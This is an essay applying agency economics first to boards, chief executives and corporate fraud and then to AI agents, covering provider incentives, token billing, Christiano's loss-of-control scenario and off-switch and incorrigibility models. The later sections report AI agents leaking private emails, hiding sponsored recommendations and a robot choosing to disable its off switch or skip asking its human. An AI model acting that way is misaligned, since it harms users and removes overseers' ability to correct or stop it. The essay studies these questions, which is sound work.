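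Taylor estimates that boards behaved as if dismissing a chief executive cost about $1.3 billion. The real cost to the company was about $300 million, including the effect of the upheaval on its profits. The other $1 billion reflected directors' own reluctance rather than a loss to shareholders. Directors may dread the work and stress of changing leaders, or the loss of a business ally or golfing friend, or they may not care very much about shareholders' returns. If the board counted only the real cost, a chief executive could underperform by $50 million a year over six years before dismissal seemed worthwhile. With the directors' reluctance included, that figure rises to about $217 million a year. In the paper's summary, Taylor more cautiously puts the total cost at "at least $200 million", but still concludes that most of it is not a real cost to shareholders.

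If directors felt no such reluctance, the model predicts that they would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year and that shareholder value would rise by 3%. Profitability would rise by only 0.5%, because bad chief executives would still do some damage before the board identified them, the extra dismissals would cost money, and boards already remove the very worst.

Taylor inferred the $1 billion from the part of boards' patience that the model cannot otherwise explain, so the figure may include good reasons for patience that the model leaves out. It is also an average across the companies, and Taylor found almost no reluctance in the larger half, perhaps because directors of well-known companies worry more about their own reputations.

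### Departures that nobody calls dismissals

Companies do not have to say why a chief executive left, and both sides usually prefer a dismissal to look like a retirement. Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired* (2011) reports that Taylor admitted his definition "probably underestimates" the true dismissal rate. Under a definition like his, a chief executive whose board gave her six months' notice to retire would not count as dismissed.

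Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, compared how often American chief executives left after good and bad results between 1993 and 2011, so they did not have to identify which departures were dismissals. Among companies whose shares had performed in the top tenth over three years, about 8% of chief executives left in a year. In the bottom tenth, about 18% did. They assumed that the 8% would have left anyway, and attributed any higher rate to worse performance.

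By this method, 4.4% of chief executives a year left because of performance, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for a few performance-related departures even at companies that did well, gave 6.4% a year, or 55% of departures. Most earlier studies classed between 13% and 21% of departures as forced.

These figures include chief executives who chose to leave, so they do not show how often boards dismissed a chief executive. The difference may not matter much to shareholders, as long as bad chief executives go. Many departures that the usual rules class as voluntary were probably dismissals, since such departures were twice as common in the worst 5% of companies as in the best 5% (13.7% against 6.8% a year).

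This weakens Taylor's conclusion, because he inferred the directors' reluctance from the low rate of dismissal. If the true rate was 4% or 6%, a smaller reluctance would explain it. Even 6% is well below the 13% that his model predicts for boards with no reluctance, but that prediction is open to doubt too. Models of this kind usually assume that an executive's ability never changes, which implies that old results should count as much as new ones, but Jenter and Lewellen found that boards responded only to results from the last three or four years.

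Even in the worst tenth of companies, however, more than four out of five chief executives were still in their jobs a year later, so the results do not suggest that boards are strict.

Dismissals seem to have been frequent lately. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* scores departures for signs that the company pushed the executive out, and it counts about three in ten departures from 2017 to 2025 as forced. The share rose from 18.7% in 2017 to 36.8% in 2018 and reached a record in 2024. If about 12% of chief executives leave each year, as in Jenter and Lewellen's data, three in ten departures would mean that companies force out roughly 3.5% of their chief executives a year.

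### How executives entrench themselves

A chief executive can also raise the cost of replacing her. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes managers who choose investments that are worth more under them than under anyone else. Suppose one project would add 10 a year to profits under any competent executive, while another would add 8 under her but only 2 under a successor, because it depends on her personal contacts. Shareholders should prefer the first, but if she chooses the second, replacing her would reduce profits by 6 a year.

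If she chooses the second project, a successor has to make up 6 a year just to match her. She can then underperform in the rest of her job by 12.7 a year, instead of 6.7, without being dismissed. The project itself costs the company 2 a year, and she can use the extra job security to demand higher pay and more perks, or to run the company as she likes.

This is hard for a board to prevent, because the board can see that the project is profitable and that she is the best person to run it. Executives also have an innocent reason to invest in the business they know best, so a company full of its chief executive's favourite projects does not prove that she was trying to protect herself.

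In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach described another way chief executives can pursue their own interests. In their model, the directors and the chief executive bargain over her pay and who joins the board. Suppose that after several good years the board expects her to earn the company 5 a year more than any successor would over the next six years. If she left, the company would lose that 30 and pay another 40 to replace her, so she can bargain for anything that costs it less than 70. She may take some of this as pay and some as directors who will not watch her closely.

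A chief executive with a good record can bargain for a less independent board. The directors have little reason to refuse, because her record suggests that she does not need much watching, but the board may then be slow to notice if her performance declines. A chief executive with a poor record lacks this bargaining power, so her board should become more independent. On this account, a weak board is partly a result of earlier success, and shareholders cannot conclude from it that anyone neglected their interests when choosing the directors.

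*Co-opted Boards* (2014) tested a similar idea by measuring how many directors had joined the board after the chief executive took office. When a board had more of these directors, poor company performance increased the chief executive's risk of dismissal by less. This fits Hermalin and Weisbach's model, but a chief executive who stays for many years will end up with a board of directors who joined after she did, whether or not she chose them.

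Jenter and Lewellen's figures suggest that chief executives' entrenchment grows less with tenure than researchers had thought. The rate of departures caused by performance falls only from 7.0% in a chief executive's second year to 5.3% after sixteen years. Under the usual rules for identifying forced departures, the rate falls from 4.6% to 1.0%, which would imply more entrenchment, but those rules tend to class any departure near retirement age as voluntary.

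### The case for job security

Some protection from dismissal may benefit shareholders. Suppose a project would reduce profits by 10 a year for two years and then raise them by 8 a year for ten, a net gain of 60. If the directors mistook the early losses for lasting underperformance, they would replace the chief executive, because 10 a year is more than the 6.7 they will tolerate. She can foresee this, so she may turn the project down unless her job is safe for a few years. Google's founders made a similar argument in 2004, when they sold shares to the public but kept shares with ten votes each for insiders.

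Security can also make a company's promises believable. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* argues that a manager who is hard to remove can trust a promise of deferred pay, despite the employer's temptation to break it that Akerlof and Katz described, so the owner can use such pay to motivate her. Taylor adds that shareholders may accept a friendly board in advance to attract a talented executive. Dismissal badly harms an executive's career, and studies he cites found that fired chief executives who find another company to run end up at one that is 90% smaller.

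Researchers who built on Ferejohn's work also saw a role for job security in politics, but officials had to earn it. Many companies protect their directors and managers whatever their record. A common protection is the staggered board, where only some of the seats, usually a third, come up for election each year, so a hostile shareholder needs at least two elections to win control. *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* found that American companies with staggered boards had a substantially lower market value relative to their assets. It also found signs that the boards were causing the lower value, and not just that weak companies tended to adopt them.

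Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe questioned this in a later study, published in 2017. They followed companies over time and did not find that adopting a staggered board generally reduced their value. The effect probably varies, because a company whose projects take years to pay off has more to gain from a patient board than one that sees results every quarter. Neither has much to gain from keeping a chief executive whose long-term projects have not succeeded despite having had enough time.

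### Fraud that nobody discovers

In the cases so far, the board knew how the company was doing. It may know much less if executives are falsifying the accounts. Researchers have the same difficulty, because they can count only the frauds that were exposed. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many went undetected.

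Andersen was one of the five biggest American accounting firms and audited about a fifth of large listed companies. A huge accounting scandal broke at its client Enron, an energy company, in late 2001 and destroyed both companies. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds. Journalists also searched these companies for similar frauds, as did short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls).

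Suppose the extra scrutiny exposed fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 1% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, the true rate was 3% in both, and ordinary scrutiny exposes one fraud in three.

Dyck and colleagues made this comparison for 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies, using frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The share that ordinary scrutiny caught ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the kind of misconduct. Their best estimate was 33%, based on the accounting problems that a new auditor is most likely to find. The true figure could plausibly be between 24% and 45%.

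The comparison assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Before the scandal, they had indeed been no more likely to be caught, and their accounts had looked no more suspicious. In 2004–06, after the special attention had faded, the two groups again did not differ significantly. The comparison also assumes that the extra scrutiny found every fraud. This is surely false, but correcting it would make the estimated share of frauds that normally come to light even smaller.

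Dyck and colleagues conclude that about 10% of large American companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. They took the share of companies where a fraud had been exposed, 3.4%, and divided it by 0.33, their estimate of the proportion of frauds that get exposed. The division is the least secure step, because the 33% comes from accounting cases. Their estimate for securities fraud as a whole was 47%, which would put the rate at about 7%. They think 47% is too high, since a new auditor would not have uncovered something like secret price-fixing. The exposed frauds are also all allegations that companies settled out of court, so some may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

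### Who exposes fraud

In an earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) read hundreds of news articles about each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies to find out who had exposed them. They set aside the cases that had emerged through a company's own governance. Of the rest, employees exposed 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, and auditors about 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that polices securities fraud, exposed 7%, and shareholders only 3%. These figures do not show how many frauds boards prevented or stopped early.

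Employees often come across fraud at work without looking for it. But the executives they would expose can usually dismiss them, and this power protects dishonest executives. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

Auditors run a similar risk. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those who had audited a fraudulent company without revealing anything. Auditors formally work for shareholders, but management generally appointed them before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed in response to Enron and similar scandals.

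Large rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the American government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. Successful claimants in the study received $46.7 million on average, so even with a 5% chance of winning, an employee who would lose $2 million in career earnings could expect to gain more than he lost. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the new legal protections for whistleblowers in the 2002 act made employees more likely to come forward.

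### Overseers who neglect their powers

Shareholders exposed few frauds partly because each of them had little to gain by looking. Directors can likewise have little to gain by replacing a chief executive. Suppose a successor would earn the company 10 million more a year for six years, a gain of 20 million after the costs of the replacement. A director who owns one share in ten thousand would get 2,000, but would have to spend months on the search and perhaps lose a friend.

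In *Predicting Public Sector Accountability* (2015), Thomas Schillemans and Madalina Busuioc found that neglect of this kind is common in government. Agency theory leads researchers to expect agents to avoid scrutiny and principals to be eager to impose it, but studies of public bodies often find an overseer who has the power to demand information, question officials and impose sanctions, and shows little interest in using it. Some agencies even volunteer accounts of their work that their overseers hardly read. Schillemans and Busuioc call this "forum drift", the forum being the body an agent has to answer to.

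The simplest agency models do not predict that boards will fail to check on chief executives, because in them the principal gets the whole benefit of better work and so has every reason to check on it. Treating the overseer as another agent, with its own interests and somebody else to answer to, would explain why a director who owns one share in ten thousand does little checking. But then somebody has to oversee the overseer, which is the difficulty Macaulay raised about Mill's checks on government. Giving the overseer more powers will not help much if it has no reason to use the ones it already has.

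## AI agents hired through a provider

Suppose the shop owner moves the ordering from her manager to an AI agent. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. A company, the provider, runs the program on its own computers and charges her for it. Unlike a director with one share in ten thousand, the owner gets the full benefit of monitoring the work closely. But she sees only the orders that arrive, and it is not obvious whom she has hired.

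### Who is the agent?

The language model picks the supplier, the quantity and the moment to buy. The provider decides which model to run, how much computation to spend on her orders, and what standing instructions to give it. Both are agents in the economic sense because they make choices on her behalf that she cannot see.

If the owner cancels, the provider loses her fees, so the threat of dismissal works on it much as it did on the manager. The software has no wage or savings to lose, and its behaviour will change only if the provider modifies it in response to losing customers. (Whether a language model might act to avoid being switched off is a separate question, which researchers study by testing its behaviour.) The provider is therefore the owner's agent, and the software does the provider's work, roughly as an employee would.

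Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, treat an organisation that adopts a language model as the principal and the model as the agent, leaving out the provider. They recommend screening models with standard tests, much as an employer looks at a candidate's degree, and monitoring the output afterwards. This suits a company that runs the model itself. A customer who rents the model can run the same tests, but the provider may then change it.

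Cheong, Hua and colleagues write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the company that trained the language model, the one that hosts it, the developer of the application and the makers of its tools all shape what an agent does, and that any of them may have interests that differ from the user's. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer who uses instructions hidden from the user to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. The shop owner might then pay 5% too much for flour without ever learning why.

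Such instructions seem to work. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. This is evidence that providers could steer agents this way, but it doesn't show how many do.

One customer who cancels costs the provider little, but the provider may use the same hidden instruction with every customer. If each of a million customers has a one-in-a-million chance of noticing the commission, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If each customer is worth 20 to the provider and the commission brings in 2 from each, the provider still gains on average unless exposure would drive away more than about 16% of its customers.

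Outsiders can also take control of an AI agent without paying anyone. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other private information after someone other than their owner called the request urgent. The agents did this because they could not reliably tell whose instructions to follow, whereas a human employee might do it for a bribe.

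### Duties of loyalty

The law of agency requires people who act for others to be loyal, disclose relevant information, act with care and obey lawful instructions. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses these rules and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents.

One of Kolt's examples is an instruction that the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed as a test of AI: make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, what to sell and how to advertise it. A human agent must interpret such an order as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes must ask her what she meant. Kolt expects AI agents to need similar rules. He also mentions software designed to remain uncertain about what its user wants, which makes it more likely to ask.

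The duty to disclose is harder to apply to AI agents. A human agent must share any information he has that the principal would want, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what information a language model has or whether its answers accurately reflect it. Kolt also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, faster and on a larger scale than any human agent could.

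Most lawyers do not think that AI agents are agents in the legal sense, and the preprint of Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus on this. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the standard American restatement of agency law, gives the reasons in an article reviewed in Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026). Agency is a relationship between two persons who consent to it, and the agent must be able to pay for losses it causes. Software is not a person and owns nothing, so DeMott regards it as a tool. Calling it an agent could also have odd results. The law often treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows, so a shop owner might count as knowing every relevant fact in every document her software had processed.

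Courts can hold a company responsible without any of this. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for wrong advice from its chatbot. The tribunal regarded the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

Engineers could still aim to make AI agents loyal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) proposes adding fiduciary duties to the methods computer scientists use to make AI systems do what people want. These duties oblige an agent to put the principal's interests before its own. Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that technology companies themselves should be "information fiduciaries", with obligations to their users like those of a financial adviser to a client.

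In *AI Agents Are Not Agents*, Pei (2026) reviewed 62 academic, policy and practitioner sources and found that they increasingly expect loyalty from the AI agent itself, as distinct from its provider. The sources often treat the user as the agent's principal. Pei warns that this view can hide the provider's continuing control. Users may end up responsible for things they cannot influence, while the software is given duties that are "ill-defined or even hollow".

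In the flour example, if the ordering software owed the shop owner a duty of loyalty, that duty would do little to protect her. She could not recover her money from the software, because it has none, and if she switched it off, the provider would still keep the commission. If the provider owed her the duty, she could claim the commission back, and the prospect of such claims would give the provider a reason not to take commissions.

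*Agents Aren't Agents* considers several ways of assigning the roles and concludes that the provider is the only plausible agent, with full responsibility for what its software does. This seems right, but it will not help users much if the provider can limit that responsibility by contract, and the same paper notes that terms of service often cap liability and rule out class actions. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, agrees that agency law has no adequate tools for the parties behind an AI agent, but thinks lawyers should adapt the law rather than abandon it.

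### Paying a share of the result

A provider that takes no commissions can still do less work than the customer would like. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study a customer who sees the quality of the output but not which large language model (LLM) produced it or how much computation it took. She offers the provider a fixed share of the result's value, and the provider pays for the computation. Extra computation always improves the result, but by less and less.

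Suppose x units of computation give a result of quality 1 − e^(−x), a perfect result is worth 10, and each unit costs the provider 1. With a share s, the provider earns 10s(1 − e^(−x)) − x. It keeps adding computation until the next bit would bring in no more than it costs, which happens at x = ln(10s):

| Provider's share | Computation | Quality | Customer's gain | Provider's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
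| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 0.67 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 0.90 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

A provider that keeps all the value does the efficient amount of work, because it bears the whole cost and receives the whole benefit. A provider that keeps 30% stops much earlier. The customer does best by offering about 32% of the value, the square root of the ratio of cost to value, √(1/10). The two sides together then gain 5.7, which is 15% less than the 6.7 they would gain from the efficient amount of work.

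The paper's main result is that when one language model is cheap and another is better but more expensive, there can be a threshold share below which the provider uses the cheap one and above which it switches. Sreenivas and Larson estimated such thresholds for pairs of small, publicly available models. In one pair, the weaker model could answer at most about 50% of a set of mathematics problems and the stronger about 82%. With the costs they assumed, the provider switches to the stronger model when its share reaches about 37%.

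Good work costs a customer more when she cannot see which language model the provider uses. By the paper's formulas, if she could specify the stronger model, she would do best to offer about 23% of the value. When the choice is hidden, that offer would get her the weaker model. Offering 37% gets her the stronger one, with about 70% accuracy. This is a better deal for her than offering 14%, the best share for the weaker model, which gets her about 43% accuracy. The difference between 23% and 37% is an agency rent, which she pays only because the provider's choice is hidden.

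Sreenivas and Larson also had a learning program play the provider. After 2,000 rounds of trial and error on the mathematics problems, its switching points were typically within 10 to 15% of the predicted ones. Some pairs of language models had no switching point. One stronger model used nearly a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) before it got anything right, so the program chose the weaker one no matter what share the provider was offered. In the simplest version of the theory, this happens only when the stronger model's extra quality is not worth its extra cost.

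The contract works only if the customer can measure quality, which in this study she could do at no cost. That is reasonable for math problems with known answers, but much less so for the shop owner, who cannot easily tell a good order from a mediocre one. If she bases payment on a measure the provider can influence, such as its own estimate of the savings, she may get inflated estimates, just as Wells Fargo got accounts that nobody wanted.

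### Billing by the token

Providers often charge for tokens processed rather than for results. Sreenivas and Larson point out that this rewards providers for long answers and for "overthinking" simple problems, and that providers can profit by secretly running a cheaper language model.

In the numerical example, suppose the provider charges 1.5 for each unit of computation that costs it 1. The customer would like 1.9 units, which would leave her with a gain of 5.7 after paying. If the provider uses 5 units instead, the result is slightly better, but her gain falls to 2.4 while the provider's profit rises from about 1 to 2.5. If the provider secretly substitutes a language model that costs it 0.5 per unit and still charges 1.5, its profit per unit doubles.

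A flat monthly fee removes the provider's reason to pad the work but gives it more reason to skimp, because the provider then pays for all the computation. Neither argument is evidence of how often providers actually pad their bills or substitute models. Researchers have begun to study how to audit token bills and when paying for checks on the work is worthwhile for a customer.

The hope of keeping a customer restrains the provider somewhat. If her future business is worth 100 to the provider and a substitution would save it 20, it gains by substituting if the chance that she will notice and leave is below one in five. She could raise that chance by occasionally sending tasks whose answers she already knows, as long as the provider cannot tell them from real ones.

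### Instructions that leave gaps

A provider that uses plenty of computation may still deliver a bad result, because nobody can write down everything the customer wants. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every case. In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that the rewards designers use to train AI systems are incomplete in the same way. Hadfield and Koh conclude from this in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that even if an AI agent is optimising something, its makers cannot be sure what.

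If the shop owner tells her software to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost but forgets to mention storage, it might buy a five-year supply of tinned soup at a discount. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that an AI system will often push something people care about to an extreme if they leave it out of the objective.

A human manager would not have bought the soup. Nor would he have invented a rival offer to frighten the baker into a lower price, even though nobody had told him not to. Law, custom and common sense fill the gaps in his instructions, and his neighbours would think badly of him if he ignored them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield worry that an AI system may have nothing like these to guide it.

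This worry is partly out of date. Language models have learned a great deal about human customs from human writing, and a current one would probably question the soup. But a model that can describe a norm may still not follow it in a new situation. Hadfield and Koh mention a language model that, after developers trained it to write insecure code, advised a user to deal with marital troubles by hiring an assassin.

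Software that asks the owner whenever it is unsure would avoid many such mistakes, but answering fifty questions a day could be as much work for her as ordering the stock herself.

### Does agency theory predict disaster?

These problems cost customers money. Economists and AI researchers have long argued about whether AI agents much more capable than today's could do far more harm.

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control of AI. Machines are good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. They can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether her election would give Bob the society he wants. As they grow more powerful, they pursue profits, low complaint rates and other measures until these no longer reflect what people care about. Systems that seek influence also tend to spread, and people may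 eventually be unable to remove them.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was a claim about agency failure, and that the large literature on agency failure did not support it. He thought losses plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the work people delegate. If delegation brings in 100 and loses 10 of it, delegating twice as much should bring in 200 and lose 20, so the principal's net gain doubles. People would end up worse off only if the losses grew much faster than the gains.

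Hanson also denied that more capable agents serve their principals worse. Economists usually model agents as perfect reasoners and still find only modest rents and failures. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running the kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse on average with abler advisers. He thought anyone who believes AI is different should have to argue for it.

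Christiano told the researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson that he did not expect unusually large rents. Ordinary ones could be enough if AI systems accumulate them. Suppose AI agents receive 10% of all income as rents and save everything, while people receive the other 90% and save a twentieth of it. The agents then save 10 for every 4.5 that people save, so more than two-thirds of new wealth goes to the agents. In Christiano's account, the greatest danger comes later, when the systems use their influence against people. Theories of rent do not cover what agents do with their gains.

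This would require AI systems to keep what they gain, or at least control it. At present the money goes to providers and other owners.

Carlier and Davidson examined the dispute in 2020 and concluded that existing economic models could not settle it. After an extensive search that included asking specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Nearly all models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI system is to do something disastrous that nobody had thought of. The results are also sensitive to small changes in the assumptions, and most models assume that somebody can enforce the contract.

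They thought agency theory could still be useful, since new models might estimate how much AI agents could gain at people's expense. These gains, or rents, should grow as monitoring gets harder and tasks get more complex. Competition should reduce them, since copying a program is much easier than training another worker.

Hanson objected that any theory can be criticised for making assumptions that may be false. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to include this unawareness in their models if models without it explained the world badly. He thought critics should either show that unawareness of AI is of a very different kind or scale, or build the models themselves. Carlier and Davidson accepted that claiming a difference of scale requires an argument, but thought a sudden, very large gap in intelligence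 would justify the claim.

Hanson is right that a general complaint about assumptions proves little, but these assumptions are the ones that protect the principal. In 1483 the twelve-year-old Edward V of England had an able protector in his uncle Richard, who took the throne for himself. This case doesn't show that able regents are worse on average, but a child ruler's safety depends on whether anyone else can restrain the regent. An economic model with enforceable contracts assumes that someone can restrain the agent. The modest rents in the literature are therefore good evidence about AI agents that courts and competitors can control, but weak evidence about any others.

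### New models of AI agents

Economists have started to model AI agents directly. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) describes firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. These agents care partly about profit and partly about a score they can raise without doing useful work, for instance by passing a test without solving the problem. The firms' owners know what the agents want and can predict what they will do, so the model leaves out the unawareness that Hanson and his critics argued about. But the owners cannot control how the agents use the capacity. When the agents divert some of it to raising the score, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful work then becomes more profitable, which draws the agents back to it.

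A second force works the other way. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the risk of a loss that reduces every firm's income but leaves the score untouched. As this risk grows, useful work becomes worth less to the agents relative to the score. An economy can therefore settle into a state with little diversion and high profits or one with a lot of diversion and low profits. Hanson's rule that losses grow in proportion to the work would be badly wrong in an economy that moved from the first state to the second.

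Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates implied a single state with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, especially because the theory is about systems like the ones that supplied the estimates.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply principal-agent theory to the programs within an AI system. Many AI products now consist of a supervising program that divides a task among several others and combines their answers. The supervisor does not have access to everything the others have read, and may not have access to the reasoning behind their answers. Rauba and colleagues argue that this is what economists call hidden information, and that it matters because some language models have pursued goals of their own in tests.

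They recommend borrowing remedies from economics and illustrate one with a gold mine. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, and the owner expects to make 1,000. If she pays him 100 only when he finds gold, he works harder and she expects to make about 1,433.

It is less clear what would serve as the bonus for a program. A developer can reward it during training, or a supervisor can give it more tasks or computing time, but these work like wages only if the program's behaviour responds to them predictably. Monitoring and better tests do not depend on this, so they are probably safer to borrow.

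Programs used to check one another may all be copies of the same language model. An error or bias in one is then likely to appear in the others, including the one that is supposed to catch it, a weakness that human teams usually lack. Such copies may also coordinate easily, which Hanson listed as one of the things that make agency problems worse.

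## AI systems that can be switched off or retrained

The developers of an AI system can respond to its misconduct by switching it off, which resembles dismissing an employee. They can also retrain it to behave differently, and employers have no comparable power over their staff.

Threatening to switch a system off deters it only if it values continuing to run. In the shop manager's inequality, g > p(D + F), F is zero for a program because it has no savings to lose and can't go to prison. If the program is also indifferent to whether it runs tomorrow, D, the value of its post, is zero too, so better monitoring will not deter it.

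A program may still value continuing to run as a means to something else. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and it has a 10% chance of being switched off on the way. Disabling its switch first would raise its chance of success from 90% to 100%. This robot has something to lose, so a threat to switch it off might influence it, but it also has a reason to prevent anyone from carrying out the threat.

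Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to prevent every attempt to fire him, perhaps by using legal technicalities or manipulating people.

An employer can raise p by checking more often or D by paying more, but she has to accept a worker's desires or hire someone else. Retraining lets developers work on a different part of the inequality, by trying to change the system's aims so that it gains nothing by diverging. But they see only what the system does, and different aims can produce the same good behavior. A system with a goal also has the same reason to avoid retraining as to avoid shutdown, because a robot that aims to fetch coffee won't fetch it if it is switched off or retrained to fetch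 tea.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a machine that would leave its off switch alone without being threatened. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is whatever is good for her, but it is not certain what that is.

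Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4, or 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch, because she uses it only to stop actions the robot would not want to take either.

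Now suppose she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. She allows 80% of good actions, which is worth 4.8, and 20% of bad ones, which costs 0.8, so waiting is worth 4. The robot still does better by waiting. But if it is 90% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7, so it no longer defers to her:

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a faultless human | Wait for a human who errs 20% of the time |
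|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 |

In this example, the robot prefers waiting to acting whenever it is more likely than she is to be wrong. Her chance of being wrong is 20%. The robot's is 40% at 0.6, so it prefers to wait, but only 10% at 0.9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human makes no mistakes, waiting for her decision is never worse than the robot's other choices, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Her decision gives the robot free information, which can't make its choice worse on average. The result holds only if her decision depends on whether the action is good. If a faulty cable cut the robot's power at random 30% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, and the robot would do better to act at once.

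A machine is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to give the child an off switch. When an adult is in charge, the right choice also depends on the stakes. If a bad action would lose 30 instead of 10, a robot that is 90% sure its action is good gets 6 by acting and 6.6 by waiting, so it goes back to asking first. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that this choice depends on only five statistics.

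A robot that learns from the human's decisions may gradually stop deferring to her. As it becomes more certain of what she wants, it has less to gain by asking, and in the original example it stops asking once it is more than 80% sure. She benefits if its confidence is justified. But if it is 90% sure about actions that are good only 60% of the time, she gets 2 per action on average, when she would have got 4 if it had asked.

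*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to a human and a machine that have different information. Hidden information can give even a loyal machine a reason not to ask. Suppose only the shop owner knows whether there will be a street fair, and only her ordering software has data on whether the supplier accepts returns. The chance of each is 50%. An extra order is worth 10 if there is a fair. Without a fair, it is worth 2 if she can return the goods and −10 if she can't.

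If the software always asks but cannot tell her about returns, she will cancel whenever there is no fair, because the order would then lose 4 on average. Asking is therefore worth 5. When the supplier accepts returns, ordering without asking is worth 6, so the software serves her better by placing those orders itself and asking only about the rest. She gains from this, but she would find it hard to tell this software from software that bypassed her for a worse reason. Letting the software tell her about returns would be safer, since she would then approve the right orders herself.

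### A machine with mistaken beliefs about human values

The robot in the off-switch game may not know what the human wants, but the possibilities it considers include the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that programmers make mistakes, and that a machine with a mistaken account of human values may see no reason to obey an order to stop. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general approach behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to learn what a person values and act on it.)

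In Carey's example, the human is one of two types, and the machine assigns each a 50% probability. The machine can take a safe action, worth 1 to either type, or a risky one, worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which would make the machine calculate that the risky action is worth 2 to the first type and 54 to the second.

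The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. It may correctly conclude from her instructions that she is the second type, but that only makes the risky action look better to it. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and the human is the second type, so she loses 50. These cases lower her average payoff by 2.5, which is more than she could gain even if everything else went perfectly.

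An off switch does not help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey it. A machine that works properly treats an order to stop as evidence about what its operator values. A faulty machine does this too, but nothing it could learn about the operator would make stopping seem better than carrying on.

Carey then supposes that the programmers have hard-coded the machine to shut down on command. The human orders the safe action. A working machine obeys, and she gets a payoff of 1. A faulty machine starts on the risky action, but she shuts it down before it does any harm and gets 0. Her average payoff is now 0.9 instead of a loss.

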